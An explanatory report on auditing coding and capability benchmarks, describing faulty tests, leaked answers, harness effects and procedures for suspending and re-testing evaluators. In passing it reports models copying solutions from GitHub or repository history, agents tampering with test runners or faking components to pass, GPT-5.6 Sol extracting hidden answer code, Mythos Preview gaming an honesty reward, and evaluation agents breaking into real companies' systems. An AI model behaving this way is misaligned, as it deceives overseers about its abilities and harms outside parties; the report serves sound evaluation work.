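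The 59.4% figure probably overstates the share of faulty problems in the whole benchmark. OpenAI picked these problems because a strong model kept failing them, and tests that reject correct solutions are one of the main reasons for such failures. If the other 362 problems were all sound, the share for the whole set would be 82 of 500, or 16.4%. For the share to reach 59.4%, 215 of those 362 problems would also have to be faulty, even though o3 solved them consistently.

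The selection would also include few problems with the opposite fault, a test that accepts wrong solutions, because such a test makes a problem easier to pass and so less likely to be among the 138. Reviewing a random sample of the other 362 would help with both difficulties, just as reading unflagged outputs reveals what a judge has missed.

The audit still undermined the top scores. If no model could fairly pass the 82 faulty problems, the highest fair score would be 83.6%, not far above the 80.9% that models had already reached. OpenAI stopped reporting results on the test. The research organisation Epoch AI still lists the test, but labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 problems it has validated on its own infrastructure.

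### The SWE-Bench Pro audit

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a harder test from Scale AI with 731 public tasks. The next day, a post on the forum LessWrong, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks. The most common problem was that the tests were too lenient, in many cases barely checking the requested feature. In one task, the tests required a bug in which the "not in list" operator had the same code as the "in list" operator, so a model that wrote it correctly would fail. The post relies heavily on Claude's analysis of the tasks, so its examples are stronger evidence than its counts.

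Over eight months, the best models' pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited the test too and published the results in July 2026 as *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and models' attempts. Software agents then investigated each flagged task several times, running tests and inspecting the code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task.

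| Result | Tasks | Share of the 731 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The filter flagged the task for review | 286 | 39.1% |
| The agents and the researcher judged it broken | 200 | 27.4% |
| The engineers judged it broken | 249 | 34.1% |
| Nobody reviewed it in depth | 445 | 60.9% |

OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the two reviews agreed in 74% of cases. OpenAI gives this figure for the kinds of fault that the agents identified, such as an overly strict test or a misleading description, not for whether a task was broken. "Not broken" was not the engineers' most common label for any of the 286 tasks, but they counted only 249 as broken, so the count probably depends on a further condition, such as the fault's severity.

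The engineers rightly formed an opinion from the description, the tests and the reference solution before they saw the automated analysis. But they reviewed only tasks that the filter had flagged, so the audit does not measure how many broken tasks the filter missed or how readily the engineers call an ordinary task broken. If only 5% of the 445 unreviewed tasks were broken, either count would rise by about 22.

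Lenient tests are the faults most likely to have been missed. Engineers chose them as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, while the agents chose them in 4.1%. The LessWrong audit, which did sample at random, found lenient tests more often than any other fault.

Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had acted before OpenAI. According to The Decoder, it replaced SWE-Bench Pro with Datacurve's DeepSWE test in its Coding Agent Index in mid-June, because some models had copied SWE-Bench Pro solutions from a project's history instead of working them out. After the change, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.8, at 73. Claude Code with Fable 5 took first place with 77.

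Codex had scored 31 on SWE-Bench Pro and between 64 and 84 on the other tests. If the index was an equal average of three tests, as it is now, replacing the 31 with a 64 would account for the 11-point gain. One component therefore determined the order of the leading agents. The change does not show how much of the old ranking was due to copying, because DeepSWE also has different tasks and the index used only a subset of hard tasks from SWE-Bench Pro.

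Scale AI, working with the model developer Reflection, published a repaired version in October. Dan and colleagues changed or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%), and the repaired version has 642 tasks. The 66% is not comparable with OpenAI's 30%, because it includes every task that had a task-specific change, even if the old version graded most solutions correctly.

| Main reason for the change | Tasks repaired | Tasks removed |
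|---|---|---|
| The grading code or environment could decide the result | 228 | 19 |
| The tests required something the instruction left out | 119 | 22 |
| The instruction gave away part of the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| The instruction contradicted the tests | 10 | 5 |
| The tests missed part of the task | 1 | 33 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

More than half of the changes concern the scoring code and the environment, which reviewers can easily overlook if they read only the task descriptions. In the old version, for example, the scoring code could not install its hidden tests if the model had edited one of the same files, even when a correct solution required that edit. This caused 44 runs by two models to fail. Because of another fault, up to 128 parallel processes started for a small file of tests, and testing crashed before any of them ran.

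### Running right and wrong solutions through the tests

The quickest way to check scoring code is to give it answers whose grade the auditor already knows. On every task in the repaired SWE-Bench Pro, the reference solution passes and an empty patch fails. Any benchmark should meet this standard, but it is a low one. An empty patch is the easiest wrong answer to reject, and the test writers had the reference solution in front of them, so its success reveals little about how the tests treat a different correct solution.

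Dan and colleagues checked for unfair rejections by having a second engineer solve each task whose instruction the first reviewers had edited. This engineer had not seen the original task or the reference solution, and the edit went into the new version only if the engineer's code passed the hidden tests. This takes far more work than rerunning the reference solution, but it directly tests whether the instruction contains enough information. They also refused to weaken a test to fit a faulty instruction, since that would change what the benchmark measures.

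Checking whether tests accept wrong solutions requires plausible wrong solutions. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 try to write patches that would pass the tests without solving the problem. It succeeded on 23 of 100 tasks sampled from the repaired SWE-Bench Pro. One patch contained a table of answers to the 16 queries in the tests. Rajan counted a patch as wrong only if it failed an additional test that the reference solution passed.

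The result suggests that the repair left many lenient tests in place, even though engineers spent 404 hours on it. This is plausible because they wrote almost no new tests, so a lenient test generally stayed unless they noticed it and removed its task. But the evidence is limited because Rajan is the paper's only author, models made nearly all the judgements about which patches were wrong, and the attacker saw the hidden tests in one of its two attempts.

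The 23% also measures what the tests would allow, and models honestly trying to solve a task produce such patches much less often. Rajan found wrong patches that passed the tests on 9 of 112 DeepSWE tasks. But of 1,344 passing patches that leading models had submitted, the review confirmed only 12 (0.9%) as wrong. This is a minimum, since the review left other suspicious cases undecided. The share of submitted passing patches that are wrong matters more for a public score, but a developer that trains a model on the same tests should worry about how many tasks have tests that a wrong patch can pass, because training rewards whatever passes.

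Auditors also have to confirm that a supposedly wrong solution is wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, when Rajan did not show the attacking model the reference solution, 28 of its 91 passing patches turned out to be that solution. Auditors have to check the tests that a model writes to close a loophole, too. Of 105 such tests with a clear result, 65 rejected the reference solution, so adding them unchecked would have made the benchmark reject correct work.

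The same approach works for tasks whose answer is a table or a measurement. Rajan corrupted reference answers from a set of scientific tasks by rescaling numbers, shuffling rows or deleting values. Five of 40 scoring programs accepted at least one clearly wrong version. One checked only the number of rows and the lowest value in each table, so it gave full marks to an answer that was missing the main results.

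### Leaked answers

A model that has seen a test's answers in training can pass without the skill the test measures, even if the test is sound. To check for this on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns, while a judge rated how much they revealed. A further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, and Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's ID number.

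Success on a task that should be almost impossible is another warning sign. GPT-5.2 solved 31 such tasks. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning included a statement that the parameter had probably been added in a particular later release of the software.

Testing whether a model has memorised answers does not reveal whether the test environment contains them. Scale AI's *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) presented its benchmark as resistant to contamination, and OpenAI's memory test seemed to support this, since no model could recite a complete reference solution. But according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Datacurve found that the test environment included each project's full version history, which contained the reference solution, so an agent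 could look it up without having memorised it.

The internet is a third source of answers. While repairing SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that a leading model had copied reference solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 tasks that it passed. When they blocked the site, the model still passed 237 of them. The other 114 account for almost 16 percentage points of its score on the 731-task test, though a few may have failed by chance on the second run. Because the model could evidently solve most of the 351 tasks without copying, counting copied answers would overstate the effect of the leak. Repeating the test with the source blocked gives a better estimate.

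The repaired version removes the version history and lets the agent connect only to the model that runs it. These changes cannot remove what models learned in training, and Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the public tasks are older than the models they tested. A certifier that needs to rule out memorised answers has to use new or unpublished tasks.

### EVMbench's answer key

Leaks and faulty items can affect the same benchmark. EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, fix and exploit weaknesses in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain and often control money. OpenAI released it with the investment firm Paradigm on 18 February 2026. It contains 120 weaknesses found in 40 earlier security audits, and an agent scores points by finding the same ones.

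On 2 March, OpenZeppelin (2026), a company that audits smart contracts, published a critical review of the benchmark. Most of the benchmark's audits came from public contests in 2024 and 2025, while the best-performing models had training data up to May or August 2025. The benchmark's makers had switched off web access during the test, but the models had probably seen many of the audit reports in training. The makers had added a marker that lets developers exclude the benchmark from future training data, but it doesn't remove reports that are already in the training data.

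OpenZeppelin then examined only audits from after August 2025, which the models were least likely to have seen. It concluded that at least four weaknesses that EVMbench classed as valid and high-severity do not exist. In one, an attacker supposedly cancels the same order twice and collects two refunds. According to OpenZeppelin, the first cancellation erases the order's owner, and the contract does not allow an order without an owner to be cancelled. Another depends on a subtraction wrapping around below zero, which the contract's programming language prevents.

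An answer key with entries like these rewards an agent for reporting weaknesses that don't exist and penalizes a more careful agent. Four of 120 entries is 3.3%, but this is only a minimum, and the actual error rate can't be calculated because OpenZeppelin doesn't say how many entries it reviewed. The four verdicts are OpenZeppelin's own assessment, and its statement includes no reply from OpenAI or Paradigm.

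The Block's *'Replacing humans is not close'* reports that EVMbench put agents' success at exploiting weaknesses at 72%, while a re-test by another security company, BlockSec, found 0% on 22 real attacks. These attacks happened after all the models in the re-test were released, so no model could have learned about them in training. Leakage may explain part of the difference, but real attacks may also be harder to reproduce than the benchmark's selected cases. Even with no successes in 22 cases, the true rate could be as high as 13%.

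### Reading transcripts and protecting the scorer

A passing score does not show how the model earned it, so someone has to read the transcripts. Artificial Analysis' *Coding Agent Index Methodology* says that the company now has an AI agent read the full record of every passing attempt on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks for agents. An attempt is rescored as zero if the tested agent altered the tests or the recorded score, took the answer from a published source, or gave a number it had not calculated. The tested agent may install software and read documentation. It may also search for the answer without success, as long as it then does the work.

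Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that passed but lost their marks on review, which is more informative than silently correcting the score. But the reviewer is Claude Sonnet 5, and the methodology gives no error rate for it. It needs to be validated like any other judge, especially because some of the attempts it reviews come from Anthropic's own models. Because it reviews only passing attempts, it also can't detect those that were wrongly failed.

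Some attacks on the scorer leave little trace in the submitted work. The original SWE-Bench Pro graded each patch in the same environment the agent had used. Dan and colleagues showed that a script could get full marks without editing any of the program's code, by replacing the test-running software with something that reports success. In real runs, some agents that could not download a component they needed made a fake one outside the patch, and passed. The repaired version grades each patch in a fresh environment, which discards changes made outside the patch. It does not catch a fake inside the patch, so the patches also need checking.

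An audit of the test environment should check whether an agent can reach the scoring code, its records or any outside system connected to them, even if the answers are stored elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated, and its August report concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for its next flagship model, describes a new evaluation based on the incident.

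### One model, two harnesses

A score can depend heavily on the harness even when it is free of leaks and grading errors. In ARC-AGI-3, a model plays unfamiliar games and has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, published two scores for it on the same day. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives 62.7% with the standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, and 99.9% with a "provider adapter", at $19,000.

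The two harnesses differ in what the model can keep from one step to the next. The standard one lets any company's model carry forward notes that it chooses to write. The adapter also preserves OpenAI's internal record of the model's reasoning and condenses long conversations, so the model can build on earlier work instead of repeating it. This memory affected the score more than the amount of reasoning did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter and reasoning effort set to none, 34 points higher than with the standard harness at maximum effort.

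The press widely compared the 99.9% with a score of 7.8% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW admits that it made this comparison too. With the standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing conversations tripled its scores. Comparing the new model with these features to the old one without them credits the new model with gains that come from the harness.

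The right score depends on the claim. A comparison between companies' models needs the standard harness, or at least the same features for each model. For a claim that a model is *incapable* of something dangerous, the highest score is the relevant one, because a malicious user can also choose the best available software. However, the reasoning that the adapter preserves is opaque, so auditors may be unable to see everything the model carried forward.

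The harness does not always matter this much. Dan and colleagues ran three models on the repaired SWE-Bench Pro with three harnesses each. GLM-5.3's and Kimi K3's scores each varied by less than two points across harnesses, while Inkling's ranged from 84.1% to 91.6%. Testing one model with several harnesses is therefore not enough to predict how much another's score will vary.

Evaluators can also check a new harness by trying to reproduce a known result. In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety did this with OpenAI's published figures for GPT-5.4. A match is good evidence that the software works as intended, but it does not show that the score is valid, because two harnesses with the same leak will produce matching scores.

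### Auditors with an interest in the result

Most of these audits came from companies that stood to gain or lose from the findings. OpenAI sells models that SWE-Bench Pro ranks, and its coding agent had done poorly on the part of the benchmark that Artificial Analysis used. Datacurve exposed the leak in SWE-Bench Pro while launching its own benchmark, which Artificial Analysis adopted in June and replaced in October. OpenZeppelin and BlockSec sell the security work that EVMbench suggested AI could take over, and OpenZeppelin's review ends by announcing its own AI security tools.

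This does not make the audits wrong, and some findings went against the auditor's interests. OpenAI had to retract a recommendation it had made only months earlier. Scale AI had good reason to defend SWE-Bench Pro, so its decision to repair or remove 480 tasks confirms the faults more strongly than another rival's criticism would have.

Readers can also trust some findings more than others. Anyone with the right skills can check the fault in OpenZeppelin's disputed contract, regardless of who reported it, by running the contract and trying to cancel an order twice. An estimate such as "about 30% broken" depends on how strict the reviewers were and which tasks they chose to examine. A certifier that relies on such an estimate should ask for the verdict and evidence on each task, and have people with no stake in the ranking repeat the review on a random sample of the tasks.

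## Suspending a faulty evaluator, tracing its effects and re-testing it

When an audit finds a fault in an evaluator, some of its earlier results are probably wrong. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro after finding broken tasks, but dropping a test doesn't change the decisions people have already based on its scores.

The operator of a faulty evaluator should first record the fault, then decide whether to issue a warning or to restrict, suspend or withdraw the evaluator. The operator next conducts a look-back, a search for earlier results and decisions that relied on the evaluator, and then repairs and re-tests it. Finally, the operator re-scores the stored outputs of the affected systems or, where that isn't possible, runs those systems again.

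### The rules for nonconforming laboratory work

ISO/IEC 17025:2017, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, already has rules for suspending faulty equipment, tracing its effects and re-testing it. Clause 6.4 covers equipment, which includes software as well as instruments. Clause 7.10 covers nonconforming work, meaning work that departs from the laboratory's own procedures or from what it agreed with the customer. Neither clause was written for language-model judges, so an operator has to add some steps of its own.

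| Step | What ISO/IEC 17025:2017 requires | Extension to AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Record the fault | Keep records of nonconforming work and the actions taken (7.10.2) | Save the judge's exact version, instructions and settings, and every output it scored |
| Choose a response | Act according to set risk levels, halting work or withholding reports if necessary (7.10.1 b); take defective equipment out of service (6.4.9) | Set criteria for a warning, restricted use, suspension and withdrawal |
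| Look back | Analyse the impact on previous results (7.10.1 c); notify customers and recall work where necessary (7.10.1 e) | Trace public scores, release decisions and any models trained on the evaluator's scores |
| Repair | Take corrective action if the fault could recur (7.10.3) | Check harm types and languages that had no fault, since new instructions can change a judge's verdicts on them too |
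| Re-test | Verify equipment before returning it to service (6.4.4); define who may authorise the resumption of work (7.10.1 f) | Set limits for sensitivity and specificity, and test them on fresh labelled cases |
| Re-score or re-run | Identify changes in a reissued report and, where appropriate, give the reason (7.8.8.1) | Give each version of the evaluator a number and publish it with every score |

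The standard governs laboratories, which issue test reports. If a certificate relied on one of those reports, its issuer has to decide what happens to the certificate.

### Recording the fault

The record should state who found the fault, which outputs revealed it and when the evaluator last passed a check. The date of that check matters more than the date of discovery, because every result since the check is suspect. An operator that checks its evaluator once a year may have to review a year of results. Operators should also keep a working copy of the faulty version to compare with the repaired one.

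The record should also include fault reports that were dismissed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how human reviewers wrongly dismissed automated warnings about some training environments, which combine tasks with code that rewards a model for completing them. The reviewers took the warnings for false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning. An evaluator's operator could also require a second person who isn't responsible for the evaluator to agree before anyone closes a report.

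### Warning, restriction, suspension or withdrawal

A warning is enough if the fault could not reverse any decision that people are likely to base on the scores. Epoch AI used one for FrontierMath, its set of very difficult mathematics problems. On 11 May 2026, it added a notice to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch said it believed most of the flags were valid and promised corrected scores after a human review. This was a reasonable response for readers who only wanted to know which model was best at mathematics. A warning would have been too weak for anyone using a low score as evidence that a model could *not* do research-level mathematics, because errors in the answer key can lower a capable model's score.

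If the fault affects an identifiable group of cases, the operator can restrict the evaluator to the rest. METR did this with its time horizon, the length of task (measured by how long a human expert takes) that it predicts a model will complete half the time. In a February progress report, METR (2026) described its test tasks as nearly saturated. On 8 May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it put a notice on *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that values above 16 hours are unreliable. The restriction makes sense because few tasks are that long. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take eight hours or more, and METR (2026) had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest.

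Suspending an evaluator is appropriate when its fault could reverse a decision and nobody yet knows how large the fault is, or when running the evaluation is itself dangerous. Withdrawal is appropriate when the evaluator can no longer support the claim and nobody intends to repair it.

The operator should write these criteria before a fault appears, because afterwards it will be under pressure to choose the most convenient response. One workable criterion is based on how far specificity would have to change to reverse the verdict, a figure that a good report already contains. In the earlier example of a model with a corrected harm rate of 14.3%, the verdict changed once specificity fell from 0.80 to about 0.73. If a new check cannot rule out a specificity that low, the operator should suspend the evaluator for that use.

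### Three values for GPT-5.6 Sol

An operator can also withhold a single result and keep the evaluator in service for other models. METR (2026) did this in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored the runs in which it cheated.

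| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considered none of these values a robust measurement. Its usual rule, which gives 11.3 hours, counts every run in which the model cheated as a failure. This can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting those runs as successes gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

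METR still concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied, which are weaker evidence than its own measurement would have been. OpenAI also had to approve the published text under a confidentiality agreement, though METR reports that this review changed none of its conclusions.

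### Anthropic's halted cybersecurity evaluations

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations on 23 July 2026, after finding records in which Claude might have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it had begun reviewing its records that day, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own models' break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, Anthropic identified three incidents in which its models had attacked real companies during the tests. This was a failure of containment, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the tests scored the models' attempts incorrectly. On 27 July, Anthropic notified Irregular, whose test environment was involved, and tried to notify the three companies, but it had not reached one of them by the time it published.

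Anthropic halted the evaluations on suspicion, before it knew how many incidents there were. It was right to stop first, since each further run could have harmed someone outside the test.

Its internal evaluations resumed after a brief pause, and external ones had resumed by 31 August under new conditions. By default, an environment can connect only to the model's own interface, and someone must verify this before each evaluation. Before the real test, evaluators should have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should also confirm that the task is solvable, because models often look for other routes when a target is offline. Prompts must give the permitted targets and state limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as facts about the environment, because the earlier claim that there was no internet access was false. A monitor must watch each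 run and end it if the model exceeds its limits.

These conditions address causes that the investigation had identified. Anthropic's pre-release tests now also include a deliberately misconfigured exercise with no permitted solution, so the original failure has become a test case. Some high-risk training environments were still suspended at the end of August, pending manual review.

### Finding the affected results and decisions

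A look-back should cover every result that the fault could have affected, not just those that look odd. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents involved six of them, or about one run in 23,500. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six.

Even a complete review of an organisation's own records can miss cases elsewhere. On 4 August, Britain's AI Security Institute reported a further incident from its own tests of Claude Mythos 5. If other organisations use an operator's evaluator, the operator has to ask them to search their records too.

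The next step is to find out how people used the affected results. A score may have contributed to a decision to release a model, a place on a public ranking or a claim in a system card. Other teams may have used the evaluator's labels to train or check their own evaluators, which would repeat its mistakes.

The effects of a faulty scorer are hardest to undo when it has supplied rewards for training, because the model has already learned from those rewards and re-scoring its old answers does not change what it learned. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that Mythos Preview was adding excessive disclaimers and caveats to game a reward intended to encourage honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training, returned to a copy of the model saved before the behaviour appeared, and changed the training environments.

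### A worked look-back

Suppose a certifier allows at most 5% of a system's outputs to be harmful. It scored 5,000 outputs from each of five systems with an evaluator whose sensitivity is 0.90, and corrected the flagged rates using a specificity of 0.90. It certified each system whose corrected rate was 5% or less.

The certifier then discovers that its calibration set contained too many harmless replies about medicine and crime, which the evaluator often mistakes for harmful ones. A fresh random sample of 2,000 harmless outputs gives a specificity of 0.94, higher than the certifier had estimated. The certifier had therefore attributed too many flags to false alarms, and the corrected rates of harmful output behind its certificates were too low.

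With the revised specificity, the Rogan-Gladen correction is

θ = (flagged rate − 0.06) / 0.84.

The intervals in the table account for sampling error in the flagged rate, the specificity and the sensitivity (estimated from 500 harmful cases).

| System | Flagged rate | Original corrected rate | Revised rate (95% interval) | Result of the look-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7% | −3.8%, recorded as 0% | 1.2% (0% to 2.7%) | Unaffected: still passes |
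| B | 10% | 0% | 4.8% (3.2% to 6.3%) | Undecidable |
| C | 13% | 3.8% | 8.3% (6.7% to 9.9%) | Changed: now fails |
| D | 20% | 12.5% | 16.7% (14.9% to 18.4%) | Unaffected: still fails |
| E | Not kept | "Pass" | Cannot be calculated | Undecidable |

System A's result should have alerted the certifier earlier. With 5,000 outputs, a corrected rate as low as −3.8% was a sign that the specificity was wrong, and the certifier hid this by recording the rate as 0%.

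A certifier with hundreds of past results can sort them by flagged rate alone. The old correction passed systems with flagged rates up to 14%. Under the revised correction, passes with flagged rates below about 8.9% stand, those between 8.9% and 11.5% are undecidable, and those above 11.5% become fails. Systems that had already failed need no further check, because a higher specificity can only raise the corrected rate here. If the specificity had been lower than assumed, the passes would stand and the certifier would have to reconsider the fails.

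The certifier should give each organisation its flagged rate, both values of the specificity and the calculation, so that it can check the result. It should then tell them the following:

- **A:** The certificate stands. An amended report replaces 0% with 1.2% and explains the change.
- **B:** The certificate is on hold, because the evidence no longer shows whether the system meets the limit. The certifier will collect more evidence by a stated date.
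- **C:** The evidence now shows that the system exceeds the limit. The certifier is withdrawing the certificate and telling the people who relied on it, and will re-test the system once the developer has changed it.
- **D:** The refusal stands, with an amended figure.
- **E:** The certificate is on hold because the certifier did not keep the records needed to recheck it. The certifier will re-test the system at its own expense.

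More evidence may not settle whether B meets the 5% limit. If its true rate is 4.8%, the certifier would need about 31,000 human labels to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. The certifier therefore needs a rule for results that remain inconclusive. Certifying a system means stating that it meets the limit, so the natural rule is to withdraw the certificate unless the evidence supports that statement.

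### Setting the pass mark before the re-test

Before re-testing a repaired evaluator, the operator should write down what error rates are acceptable, how many cases the test will use and what kind of output they will come from. If the operator sees the results first, it will be tempted to accept whatever error rates the repair achieved.

Suppose an operator wants to claim, at 95% confidence, that its evaluator misses fewer than 1% of harmful outputs. If the true miss rate were 1%, the chance of catching all of n independent harmful cases would be 0.99ⁿ. To support the claim, that chance must be no more than 5%:

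0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The operator therefore needs 299 harmful cases and no misses. It needs 473 cases if it decides in advance to allow one miss, or 628 if it decides to allow two. It can't start with 299, find a miss and then extend the test to 473, because that gives a bad evaluator a second chance to pass.

All 299 cases must be harmful. If 2% of outputs are harmful, people would have to read about 15,000 random outputs to find that many. The cases must also represent the harm the claim covers, so 299 rewordings of one request for a bomb recipe would not qualify.

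This test will often reject a good evaluator. One that misses 0.5% of harmful outputs, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of catching all 299, and one that misses 0.1% has a 74% chance. An operator that expects a few misses should plan a larger test that allows them.

### Fresh cases and old outputs

The re-test must use new cases. The cases that exposed the fault are useful for checking that the repair worked, but the people who made the repair have studied them and may have fixed little else. Repeated attempts weaken the result even if each one uses new cases. An evaluator with a miss rate of exactly 1% has about a 5% chance of passing a single attempt, but a 23% chance of passing at least once in five. The operator should report how many attempts it made.

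It should also run the old and new versions on the same outputs. Here is a hypothetical comparison on 500 harmful outputs.

| | New version flags it | New version misses it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version flags it | 380 | 20 | 400 |
| Old version misses it | 45 | 55 | 100 |
| Total | 425 | 75 | 500 |

Sensitivity rises from 80% to 85%. Both versions scored the same outputs, so only the 65 on which they disagree affect the difference. The 95% interval for the improvement is about 2 to 8 percentage points. Two separate samples of 500 would have given an interval of roughly 0 to 10 points, barely excluding zero.

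Someone should read the 20 outputs that only the old version caught. If they are scattered across subjects, the new version is probably better overall. If 15 of them concern self-harm, the repair has created a new fault, and the operator should not use the new version to check for self-harm.

Some checks need no human labels because the operator knows which way the score should move, and a move the other way points to a weakness in the scoring formula. METR (2026) changed Claude Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although these results were strictly better than the real ones, the model's estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. A few failures on easy tasks had flattened the curve fitted by METR's formula, and without them the curve was steeper and crossed the 50% line at a shorter task length.

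### Re-scoring or running the systems again

Once the evaluator passes its re-test, the operator can correct the old results. If the fault was in the grading, the operator can regrade the stored answers. If the fault changed what the models saw or did, the stored answers don't come from the intended test, so the models have to take it again.

According to the change log in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch AI dealt with two faults in January 2026, one in the grader for a problem and one in the statement of another problem. For the first, Epoch re-graded the models' earlier solutions and gave credit to five versions of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5. For the second, it corrected the statement and re-tested every model that had scored above 10% on the benchmark, and two of them solved the problem. Leaving out the weaker models saved work at little risk, since one problem out of 48 could add only about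 two percentage points to a model's score. Epoch also raised the benchmark's version number so that readers can tell which scores came before the change.

METR's correction of March 2026 needed only a new calculation. METR models the chance that an AI system completes a task as

p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where t is how long the task takes a person, h is the system's 50% time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The software that estimated h and β also included a penalty on large values of β, which made every curve too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds on most tasks in the set, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%. For example, if a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks and β is 1, its horizon is 4 × 4^(1/1), or 16 hours. If β is 0.8, the horizon is 4 × 4^(1/0.8), or about 23 hours.

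METR fixed the mistake on 3 March. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models. The mistake had tended to raise the horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones, so it made progress look faster than it was. The values for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had been public for only 11 days, but the penalty had affected older results too.

The reduction is small compared with METR's stated uncertainty, which is often a factor of two in each direction. The mistake in the formula still needed correcting, because those intervals account only for the choice of tasks and for chance. A 20% cut would lower a 12-hour horizon to 9.6 hours, which would take it below a ten-hour limit.

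METR then looked for other weaknesses in its method. Fitting other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. Leaving out METR's public tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to just over seven, mainly because the model did very well on a few public research tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on those tasks. Most of the alternative estimates stayed within the published intervals, and METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the choice of formula.

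### FrontierMath v2 and the scores that stayed old

When Epoch AI first released FrontierMath, it estimated that 7% of the problems contained errors. The review behind the May warning found errors in 42%, or 147 of the original 350, according to the 12 June 2026 version of Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Epoch corrected 135 of these problems and removed the other 12, leaving 338 in the benchmark.

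Epoch re-ran "a selection of notable models", with others to follow, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which reposts Epoch's announcements. Scores rose, and the rankings stayed broadly similar. Epoch keeps the old version's scores on a separate page marked "old", which is a good way to handle models it has not re-run because it stops readers from mistaking a change of test for an improvement in the models.

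It is harder to tell how much the errors lowered any one score. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a marketing agency's article, reports that GPT-5.5 scored about 35% on the old version of Tier 4, the hardest set, and 72.5% on the new one, and attributes the rise mostly to the corrections. The old figure corresponds to 17 of the 48 unpublished problems. Epoch corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, leaving 41 unpublished. Even if the model had failed all 19 faulty problems and then solved all 12 corrected ones, it would have reached only 29 of 41, or 71%. That is unlikely, so different settings or luck probably contributed too. Publishing each model's score on the unchanged problems from both runs would separate the effect of the corrections from that of settings and luck, because the corrections can't account for any difference there.

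METR faced a similar choice in January 2026, when it enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228. It publishes the results from both versions side by side. The larger set also narrowed the uncertainty. The upper end of Claude Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times.

### Suspending too readily or too late

Suspending an evaluator costs something whether or not the suspected fault is real, while leaving it in use does harm only if the fault is real. The operator should therefore suspend it when

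probability that the fault is serious > cost of suspension / cost of relying on a faulty evaluator.

If a wrong certificate would do 20 times as much damage as a two-week delay, a 5% chance of a serious fault is enough to justify the delay. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but even a rough ratio shows why operators should not wait for proof of a fault before suspending an evaluator when the stakes are high.

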